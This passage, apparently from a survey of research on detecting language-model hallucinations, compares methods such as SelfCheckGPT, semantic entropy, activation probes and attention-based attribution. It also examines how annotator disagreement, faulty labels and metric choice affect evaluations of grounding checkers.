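For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. Each detector's score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would score 73%. The judge version scored 93.4% and the entailment version 92.5%. The best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5%.

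Manakul and colleagues also replaced SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, which made it a source-based checker. The judge version's correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Normally, SelfCheckGPT uses the model's own samples as a substitute source, so any error the model makes consistently will appear in them too.

### Semantic entropy

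Answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but a detector that compares exact words or their probabilities treats them as different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, measure variation in meaning instead:

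1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is a group's share of the total probability.

The standard version weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them. A simpler version counts answers instead, so it needs only the model's text, and it performs about as well.

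Suppose a model is asked ten times who led the 1953 Everest expedition. Seven answers name John Hunt, two name Edmund Hillary and one names Eric Shipton. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the three terms of the sum are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30, and ten with the same meaning would give 0.

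| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Is the most common answer true? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Hunt, 2 Hillary, 1 Shipton | 0.80 | Yes |
| 10 "Hillary was a New Zealander" | 0 | Yes |
| 10 "Hillary was Australian" | 0 | No |

The third row shows a misconception. If the model learned from its training data that Hillary was Australian, it repeats the error every time. The detector then scores the error as safe and the correct answer about Hunt as riskier.

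Farquhar and his co-authors say they aim to catch only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that also vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities from the same samples, but still reports that consistently confident hallucinations are difficult to identify.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model to rate its own answer. The tests were closed-book because the models made too few mistakes to study when the prompt included the relevant passages.

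The grouping step can also go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave only the year a television service launched, 1998, and others gave the exact date, 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate groups, so a correct answer received a high entropy.

Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into 150 claims and had an LLM write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the score was the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This version worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it can require dozens of extra model calls for one paragraph.

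### Training a probe on the model's activations

A cheaper approach uses the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for each token. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only **w** and *b*, until the probabilities match a set of labelled examples as closely as possible.

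Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to find invented names, dates and citations. They prompted models for long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation and label it supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two labels as hallucinations and gave each token the label of the phrase it belonged to.

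A hallucinated phrase such as "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its final digits, so part of the training objective uses only the highest-scoring token in each phrase. This requires at least one high score in a hallucinated phrase and low scores for all tokens in a supported one.

Obeso and his co-authors also trained a stronger version with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the language model. Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

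| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia questions | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probe was trained on neither medical answers nor mathematics, so its signal is not limited to the kinds of error in its training data. It also runs while the model is writing, so a system can stop mid-sentence and reply "I don't know". But at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported items in the long factual answers, the linear probe catches 65% of the invented ones and the adapter version catches 72%. When Obeso and colleagues used the adapter version to stop wrong answers to short factual questions, they lost about half of the correct answers in order to reduce errors meaningfully.

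The labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a test, Claude found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. Their probe averaged 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and did even worse on types of question missing from its training data. But it was trained on only 400 examples per dataset, compared with about 25,000 in the later study. The later results also weaken their argument that confabulations must be a large share of all errors. They had based it on the finding that semantic entropy, which detects only confabulations, beat a probe that could in principle detect other errors too.

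*OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four main models. On question answering, an established probe called SAPLMA had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81, while semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.66. The comparison favours probes somewhat, because each dataset supplied both training and test examples, and because semantic entropy used five samples instead of ten. Access to the model's internals does not guarantee a better detector. When the detectors were divided into three groups by their level of access to the model, the groups' average AUROCs on Llama 3.2 3B were within 0.6 percentage points of one another.

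### What a probe picks up

More complex probes seem to detect hallucinations little better than linear ones. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared matched pairs of correct and hallucinated answers and found that the two groups differ mainly in their average activations, along a single direction. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. A plain linear probe had an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complex designs. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that non-linear probes came within 0.01 of linear ones in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

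Scores this high may partly reflect how researchers construct the pairs. *PARALLAX* (2026) examines a medical dataset in which GPT-4 could see the reference answer when it wrote the answers. On that dataset, one detection method had picked up agreement with the reference text, which it would not find in ordinary use. Lee and his co-authors limit their claims to paired examples.

It is also unclear whether a probe detects the writer's uncertainty at all. When Obeso and colleagues ran probes on answers written by other models, AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, so much of the signal must come from how a model processes the text rather than from having written it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether the result is true. If so, both a probe and semantic entropy could miss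 a false fact that the model recalls as easily as a true one.

### Why confidence is neither grounding nor attribution

Sampling methods measure how consistent a model is, and the probes above estimate truth from internal signs of error. Neither compares the answer with a source. Suppose a model copies the wrong height, 8,840 m, from the Everest sources in all ten samples. The answer is false but passes the grounding and attribution checks. If the model instead ignores the sources, answers 8,849 m from memory every time and cites Source 1, the answer is true but fails both checks. Semantic entropy is 0 in both cases because the samples all agree.

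A probe trained to predict truth also can't be expected to flag a wrong citation, because "Hunt led the expedition" is true whichever source the model cites for it. Obeso and colleagues state that their method does not target contradictions of a supplied source. It may also miss the error in "Hillary was Australian", where the person and the country are both real and only the relation between them is wrong.

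Two studies from 2026 use a model's internals but bring the source back in. The first, by Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, uses *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. It covers summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. The method, ClinTrace, has four steps:

1. Split the source into sentences.
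2. For each token in the summary, average its attention to the source over all parts of the network, and add up the total for each source sentence.
3. Assign the token to the source sentence with the highest total. A summary sentence cites every source sentence to which enough of its tokens point.
4. Combine those highest totals into a score for the summary sentence. A low score means that attention was spread thinly, which the method treats as a sign of hallucination.

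The citations matched those chosen by Claude Opus 4.6 with an F1 of 88% to 97% on text-only inputs, compared with 27% to 42% for the baselines. The same signal was much less reliable for detecting hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.767 on HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, and 0.586 on the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. A simple measure of similarity between each summary sentence and its closest source sentence scored 0.764 and 0.697, respectively.

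Those attention scores also use whichever way of combining tokens worked best for each model. Averaging worked best on the medical model but gave 0.518 on Qwen3-8B, close to guessing. Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training makes attention more informative, but the two models come from different generations of the Qwen family, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

For the medical model, withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of summary sentences raised the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. Attention alone is not enough to detect unsupported statements, because a model can attend closely to a source sentence and still misreport it. With Qwen3-8B, for example, the method usually identified the right source sentences but could hardly tell supported statements from unsupported ones.

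In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) use a second model, the observer, to read the retrieved passages, the question and the finished response. A linear probe then uses the observer's activations to estimate whether any part of the response is unsupported. The observer needs only text, so the method works even when the model that wrote the response is closed. Although the probe uses a model's activations, it measures grounding, because the source is part of the input and the training labels record support.

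Probes trained on the activations of four observer models, using 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same models directly whether anything in a response was unsupported, the AUROCs were 0.418 to 0.728, so the activations held information that the direct replies did not. MiniCheck scored 0.663 on the same responses, but unlike the probes, it had not been trained on RAGTruth's labels. The probe's default threshold worked better on responses from some models than others, and its F1 was only 0.40 on responses from the two models that hallucinated least, about 10% of the time.

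### Faulty labels and long answers

A detector's AUROC depends on which answers the researchers labelled as wrong. Many studies of question answering used ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure designed for summaries, and called an answer a hallucination if it scored below 0.3 against the reference answer. If the reference is "John Hunt", the correct answer "The 1953 expedition was led by John Hunt, a British army officer" scores 0.29, because most of its words are not in the reference, and so counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "John Smith" scores 0.50 and counts as correct.

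In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had people assess 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Each method caught 96% of the real errors.

They then retested six detectors with labels from the judge. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's chosen words were, had the largest drop. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one combination of model and dataset. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but the drop is 31% of the original score. Semantic entropy held up best. Its average AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral 7B and rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, on Llama 3.1 8B.

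ROUGE had favoured detectors that respond to length. Answers of more than 100 tokens almost always fell below its threshold, whether or not they were correct, so a detector could score well by flagging long answers. Under the judge's labels, wrong answers still tended to be longer. Janiak and colleagues therefore tested length itself as a detector, with five example answers in each prompt:

| Detector | AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC on Mistral 7B |
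|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore (variation in activations across samples) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Average length beat every method except semantic entropy on Mistral but was behind most of them on Llama, so it can compete with the complex methods but doesn't replace them.

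*HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, found a stronger effect. Predicting hallucinations from length alone gave an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the type of case raised it only to 0.858. But on questions that call for short, specific replies, length predicted hallucinations no better than guessing.

Arithmetic may explain part of the effect. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with two claims contains an error about 10% of the time, and one with twenty claims about 64% of the time. A detector that flags long answers would then look useful even if it couldn't identify any false claims. Scoring individual claims or phrases, as Obeso and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

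The way a study treats refusals can also affect its results. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, while *OpenHalDet* leaves them out. Both use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but on questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC of semantic entropy is 0.76 or 0.77 in Janiak and colleagues' study and 0.63 in *OpenHalDet*. The studies also differ in their datasets and number of samples, so the treatment of refusals is only one possible reason for the gap.

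### When detection is possible in principle

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study whether any detector could be fully reliable. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One world is the real one, but the detector isn't told which. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, and every one eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model can produce any given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

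Detection is usually impossible if the detector is given only true statements. Suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model can produce all of them. In one possible world every number is "true", and in each of the others only the numbers up to some limit are. A detector that has been given 1 to 1,000 can't determine whether larger numbers are also true or the model is wrong about everything above 1,000. The same problem remains however many more numbers it is given. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out which world is the real one from true statements alone. Mathematicians have known since 1980 that few collections of worlds allow this.

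Detection becomes possible for every collection in the framework when the detector is given labelled false statements. Any falsehood the model can produce eventually appears among them, so the detector only has to check whether the model can produce each one.

The proofs assume that every statement is clearly true or false, the labels contain no mistakes and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. There are no prompts, and the detector judges whether the model *ever* hallucinates, not whether a particular answer is wrong. Most of these assumptions make the detector's task easier, which strengthens the negative result but limits the practical value of the positive one. The negative result rules out a guarantee of eventual success, but semantic entropy, which uses no labelled errors, could still do better than chance. The positive result supports training on labelled errors, as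 Obeso and colleagues do, but it doesn't limit how many examples a detector needs or cover labels as noisy as theirs.

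## Whether automatic checkers agree with people and with one another

Accuracy usually measures how often a checker's verdicts match human labels. But people disagree about whether a source supports a claim. A checker can therefore lose points for contradicting a mistaken label, or gain them for repeating one.

### How often annotators agree

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had 18 annotators judge whether a supplied text supported each sentence of an answer. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. Labels that two annotators agreed on were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the length of the texts made the task harder.

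Raw agreement can be misleading because two people who label at random will sometimes match. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each accept 50 of 100 claims and agree on 92. Chance would give 50 agreements, so kappa is 0.84. If each accepts 94 claims instead, chance would give about 89 agreements, and the same 92 agreements give a kappa of only 0.29.

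Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree, if almost every claim is supported. *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for recommender systems, had this problem with 105 claims that three people labelled. It also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided labels. AC1 was 0.89 for whether a claim was at least partly supported. On a four-step scale from "supported" to "contradicted", each pair of annotators chose labels no more than one step apart on 97% to 98% of claims.

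In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement between annotators fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported being unsure. This figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Asking annotators to record their doubts is an easy way to find ambiguous claims.

### Why annotators differ

One reason for disagreement is that a cited source may support only part of a sentence. For example, a sentence might give both the date of the Everest ascent and the expedition's leader but cite a source that supports only one of them. Some datasets have a "partially supported" label for such sentences, while others make annotators choose between "supported" and "unsupported".

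Annotators also differ in how much they will infer. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes two habits that earlier research found among annotators labelling entailment. Some accept a small, plausible addition that the source doesn't state, and some accept a claim because its wording resembles the source's. Background knowledge also matters, because a reader who already knows that Hunt led the expedition may not notice that Source 1 leaves him out.

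Finally, annotators may have more information than the checker. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets of AI answers with sources and reduced their varied labels to "attributable" and "not attributable". Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the benchmark scored only about 80% macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

Li and colleagues then examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made without this training. They attributed 66% to missed details or poor inference. In one case, the source described a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and the model accepted the claim that he had become a traitor. They traced another 26.8% to a difference in information. The annotators had often seen the whole web page and the earlier claims in the answer, while the model received only an extract.

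One of those cases looks misjudged. The annotators accepted the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002, and GPT-3.5 rejected it. Li and his co-authors thought the extract could not justify the annotators' label. But according to the extract, Ireland could next appear in 2026, 24 years after its last appearance, which puts that appearance in 2002. The label is right if a reader may do the subtraction, as with George Harrison's age.

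### People and GPT-4o at TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has compared search systems for over thirty years. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) compared human and LLM judgements, on a large scale, of whether sources support an answer. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 45 systems on 36 topics.

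NIST's trained assessors judged whether the first passage cited by each answer sentence gave it full, partial or no support. GPT-4o labelled the same sentence-passage pairs. The assessors labelled 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and for the other 14 they saw its label first. The kappas below are calculated from the published label counts and match rates.

| | Assessors worked from scratch | Assessors saw GPT-4o's label |
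|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Assessors chose "no support" | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4o chose "no support" | 18% | 19% |

The assessors may have deferred to GPT-4o's label on the screen, and the topics were different, so the higher agreement in the last column doesn't show that the labels made the assessors more accurate.

Another person independently relabelled 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed. In the first group of topics, this person matched GPT-4o on 51% of pairs and the original assessor on 31%. In the second group, the figures were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The result does suggest that many human labels were wrong, but only one person did the relabelling, and that person rejected GPT-4o's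 label in nearly half of the disputes. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it can't show how often GPT-4o is right overall.

Human assessors and GPT-4o made different mistakes. The assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, or chose "partial support" when the passage was only on the same theme as the sentence.

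Despite these differences, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the systems similarly. The track gives 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and none otherwise, and averages the points for each system. Thakur and his co-authors compared the two rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was above 0.79, so about nine pairs in ten were in the same order. GPT-4o gave higher scores than the assessors, but this does not change a ranking if every system's score rises by about the same amount.

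Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe the 2025 track in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. The track kept the three levels of support but replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, a model with public weights. It again used NIST assessors for comparison.

### Agreement depends on the people and the measure

A checker's average score can match people's even when its scores for individual answers don't. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and a GPT-5.4 judge scored a student policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for grounding. The people's scores averaged 1.63 and the judge's 1.67, but their agreement on individual answers, measured by kappa, was only 0.40. Such a judge may be good enough to estimate a chatbot's overall grounding, but not to decide which answers to block.

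The choice of annotators can matter even more. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. One of the qualities they rated was consistency with the article, which is close to grounding. An LLM judge's consistency scores correlated at 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 with the crowdworkers'.

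Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But their average had almost no correlation with the experts' average (0.01), so the two groups were apparently measuring different things. Larger judges agreed more closely with the experts but no better with the crowdworkers. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The experts had seen one another's scores before their second round of rating, which may have made their answers more alike. High agreement within a group shows that its labels are repeatable, but not that they measure support.

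### Eight scorers on the same claims

Ding and colleagues asked whether a scorer that works well on one dataset can be trusted on another. Their 2026 audit covers eight scorers:

- a count of shared words;
- two measures of similarity in meaning, MiniLM and MPNet, which convert each text to a list of numbers and compare the lists;
- a blend of word overlap and MiniLM;
- BERTScore;
- an entailment model trained on general sentence pairs;
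- an entailment model trained on fact-checking data;
- MiniCheck, the small trained checker.

BERTScore converts every token in both texts to a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. Many paraphrases therefore score well, but BERTScore doesn't test whether one text entails the other. "Everest is 8,840 m high" and "Everest is 8,849 m high" would get a very high score because only one figure differs.

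The audit covers three tasks. The first is to find the passage that a sentence came from. On a test with five misleading passages added, ranking by similarity in meaning put a correct passage first 93% of the time, compared with 78% for word overlap and 59% for an entailment model. The entailment model did best on another dataset, HotpotQA, with 98%. The second task is to verify short fact-checking claims. On 4,000 of these, the entailment models and MiniCheck had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89, while the other scorers had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.63.

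The third task, and the main part of the audit, is to predict whether people judged that a source supports a sentence in an AI answer. It uses 1,610 labelled items from four of the datasets in *AttributionBench*. AttributedQA has short factual claims, and LFQA has long answers to questions from "Explain Like I'm Five". Stanford-GenSearch comes from AI search engines, and ExpertQA from specialists' questions. These are the AUROCs, with the best in each column in bold:

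| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 |
| MiniLM similarity | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 |
| MPNet similarity | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | **0.618** |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | **0.909** | **0.838** | 0.569 |
| Entailment model, general | **0.904** | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 |
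| Entailment model, fact-checking | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 |

The general entailment model is the best scorer on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore is best. Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight scorers, 23 are in the opposite order on the two datasets. LFQA's greater difficulty alone can't explain this, since it would lower the scores without reversing their order.

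The cause is less clear. LFQA's sources average 321 words, compared with 103 for AttributedQA, and Laban and colleagues had already found that entailment models trained on single sentences struggle with long texts. But letting the model read twice as much text did not help. On HAGRID, a separate dataset with long answers and short quoted sources, the same model scored 0.800, the best of the eight. Long answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, though long sources still might be. Source length isn't the only factor, however, because the model scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA even when Ding and his co-authors compared sources of similar length.

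Word overlap scores 0.802 on LFQA, which suggests that supported sentences there often stay close to the source's wording. This similarity may raise BERTScore's result on LFQA even if BERTScore is not good at judging support in general. On ExpertQA, no scorer does much better than guessing.

### The cost of choosing a checker from other datasets

A team without labels for its own task might choose the scorer with the best average on published datasets. Ding and colleagues tested this by hiding one dataset at a time and choosing the scorer with the best average on the other three. They measured the cost as *regret*, the difference in AUROC between the chosen scorer and the best one for the hidden dataset. The table follows from their AUROCs:

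| Hidden dataset | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | Entailment model, general | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |
| **Mean** | | | | **0.172** |

More than half of the total comes from the entailment model's failure on LFQA, which has only 168 items. Without that model, the mean regret is still about 0.12, so the problem doesn't depend on it alone. Ding and his co-authors also tried a more cautious rule, which minimises the worst regret on the visible datasets, but it made the same choices.

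MiniCheck was the steadiest scorer, with a mean regret of 0.044 when used on all four datasets, though a team would need results from all four to know to choose it. The audit then tested eight other datasets from LLM-AggreFact. Four scorers came first on at least one of them, and the general entailment model's scores ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. MiniCheck came first on four, with a mean regret of 0.015. LLM-AggreFact may favour MiniCheck, since the same researchers built both.

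Ding and colleagues call a scorer portable if it is statistically close to the best on every dataset, and none of the eight scorers meets that standard. But if a loss of up to 0.10 is acceptable, MiniCheck qualifies on the four main datasets. A team without any labels would therefore do better with MiniCheck than with whichever scorer led a recent benchmark.

The audit tests individual items, so it doesn't show that changing the scorer would change the ranking of complete AI systems. The TREC results show that rankings can stay similar despite many disagreements over individual sentences, but they concern one LLM judge, not these eight scorers.

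### LLM judges and LLM annotators

Ding and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge on 120 items from each dataset. Its AUROC was 0.918 on AttributedQA, 0.878 on LFQA, 0.794 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.731 on ExpertQA. All four scores were well above chance, and on ExpertQA it did much better than every other scorer. BERTScore scored higher on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch, but it was tested on the full datasets rather than 120-item samples.

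The judge cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and its scores could vary between runs. It also failed to return a usable score for 72 of the 480 items. If those were the hardest items, leaving them out would overstate the judge's performance. Giving each a neutral score of 0.5 lowers the AUROCs to between 0.708 and 0.892. But the judge saw only the first 1,500 characters of each source. The average LFQA source is probably longer, so the judge might have done better with the full text.

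In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 items as attributable or not. The models agreed with each other (kappa 0.83) more than with the human labels (kappa about 0.47). When the human labels are split evenly, a kappa of 0.47 means matching them about 73% of the time. The models matched the human labels on 93% and 88% of the AttributedQA items, but on only 58% and 63% of the ExpertQA items. On Stanford-GenSearch, the models had a kappa of 0.90 with each other, but their labels still differed from the human labels.

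Two models from different companies can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. The human labels may also be wrong, or based on a web page that the models did not see. The pattern was similar in TREC. On the disputed pairs from the first group of topics, Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o, while the independent person had 0.29. Some of the models' agreement therefore probably came from shared habits, such as choosing "partial support", which each did for about half of the disputed pairs.

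### Scores that hide a useless detector

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six sets of metrics on four datasets. Two of the datasets had labelled responses. In Begin, people had judged whether replies in a conversation stuck to a supplied text, and in HaluEval, ChatGPT had written wrong answers on request.

Critic, an entailment model trained on conversations, had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.83 on the three parts of Begin, but 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of HaluEval. An LLM judge was the most dependable, with scores between 0.66 and 0.84. The paper calls this judge GPT-4, but its appendix lists it as the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

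On one part of Begin, a metric for factual consistency had an F1 score of 0.75, almost as high as Critic's 0.77, even though the metric labelled 2,949 of the 2,950 responses as hallucinations. About 83% of these really were hallucinations, and the F1 here is a weighted average over the two labels, so the more common label dominates the score. Balanced accuracy would have revealed the problem, since a detector that flags everything scores 50%.

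Kulkarni and colleagues also applied the metrics to new responses from 37 language models, and the metrics disagreed about whole systems. As models grew larger, scores improved on some metrics and got worse on others. Google's Gemma models, which often declined to answer, got low scores on a metric based on similarity to the reference text but higher scores from Critic and the LLM judge. The choice of metric changed which models looked better, which bears on the question that Ding and his co-authors left open. But the new responses had no human labels, so the study can't show which metric was right.

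### Long sources and wrong labels

Another weakness of HaluEval is that a model wrote its hallucinations on request. Such hallucinations seem to have a recognisable style, so a detector can learn the style instead of comparing the answer with the source. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect hallucinations and tested it on several datasets. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where the errors occurred naturally.

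Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers from three models, each with a source text. The sources average 9,300 characters and the longest has 94,000. To find more errors, Chen and her co-authors chose questions where the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, and 35% of the answers in the finished benchmark contain a hallucination. These are the F1 scores by length of source:

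| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.694 |
| The same judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 | 0.675 |
| Trained 7-billion-parameter model | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 | 0.663 |

Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.52 at this rate of hallucination, so even the best scores are modest. The plain LLM judge did as well as the specialised detectors overall and better on long sources. On RAGTruth, though, it scored 0.617 and the trained model scored 0.671. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are in each group, so the table is more reliable for comparing detectors than for measuring the effect of length.

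Chen and colleagues then replaced the correct test labels with faulty ones. When an LLM judge supplied the labels, about 25% were wrong. The judge with three examples had an F1 of 0.929 against those labels, compared with 0.692 against the correct ones. SelfCheckGPT's F1 rose only from 0.675 to 0.763. The two detectors were nearly equal but appeared far apart because the judge's errors matched those in the labels.

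Other kinds of error had different effects. With random mistakes in 15% of the labels, every detector looked worse than it was, and F1 scores fell to about 0.61. Chen and her co-authors also made 15% of the labels wrong by using annotators' dissenting votes. When the votes came from one or more randomly chosen annotators, every F1 score stayed within 0.014 of its true value. When they were drawn at random from all the annotators' dissenting votes, the scores fell by 0.03 to 0.06, and the trained model's score was slightly lower than with random mistakes. You therefore can't predict how far off a score will be from the amount of label error alone.

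Faulty training labels also reduced the trained model's F1, from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The judge with three examples hardly changed.

### Choosing a checker for a particular use

Ding and colleagues recommend defining the task, comparing several scorers on human-labelled examples from the intended use, and reporting the winner's uncertainty and any items left out. With the precautions that the other studies suggest, the procedure has five steps:

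1. **Define support.** Decide whether partial support counts, how much a reader may infer, and whether a true statement that the source lacks should pass.
2. **Collect real answers.** Take them from the system that the checker will monitor, and include long sources. Don't ask a model to write the errors.
3. **Label them independently.** At least two people should label each item without seeing a model's verdict. They should see the same text as the checker, and record any doubts. Another person can settle disagreements.
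4. **Compare several checkers.** Include a cheap trained checker, an LLM judge and a simple rule that flags everything. Count the items that each one fails to score.
5. **Test the choice on fresh items.** If a checker needs a threshold, set it on one part of the sample and measure performance on the rest.

The audit shows what can go wrong when a team chooses a checker without such labels, but it does not test how reliable a choice based on a small sample is. In LFQA, 168 items were enough to show that BERTScore did better than the general entailment model, which was 0.378 behind, but not that it did better than MiniCheck, which was 0.057 behind. A sample of that size can rule out a bad checker. If two good checkers score too close to tell apart, the team can choose the cheaper one.

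## Benchmarks of short factual questions

Grading is much simpler when a question has one short answer that the testers already know. Benchmarks of short factual questions ask for a name, date, place or number, and an LLM judge usually compares the reply with a reference answer. Most are closed-book, so they test what a model can recall. Many also record whether the model declines to answer when it can't recall the fact.

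These benchmarks measure factuality and don't check sources, so a right answer gets full marks even if its citation is wrong.

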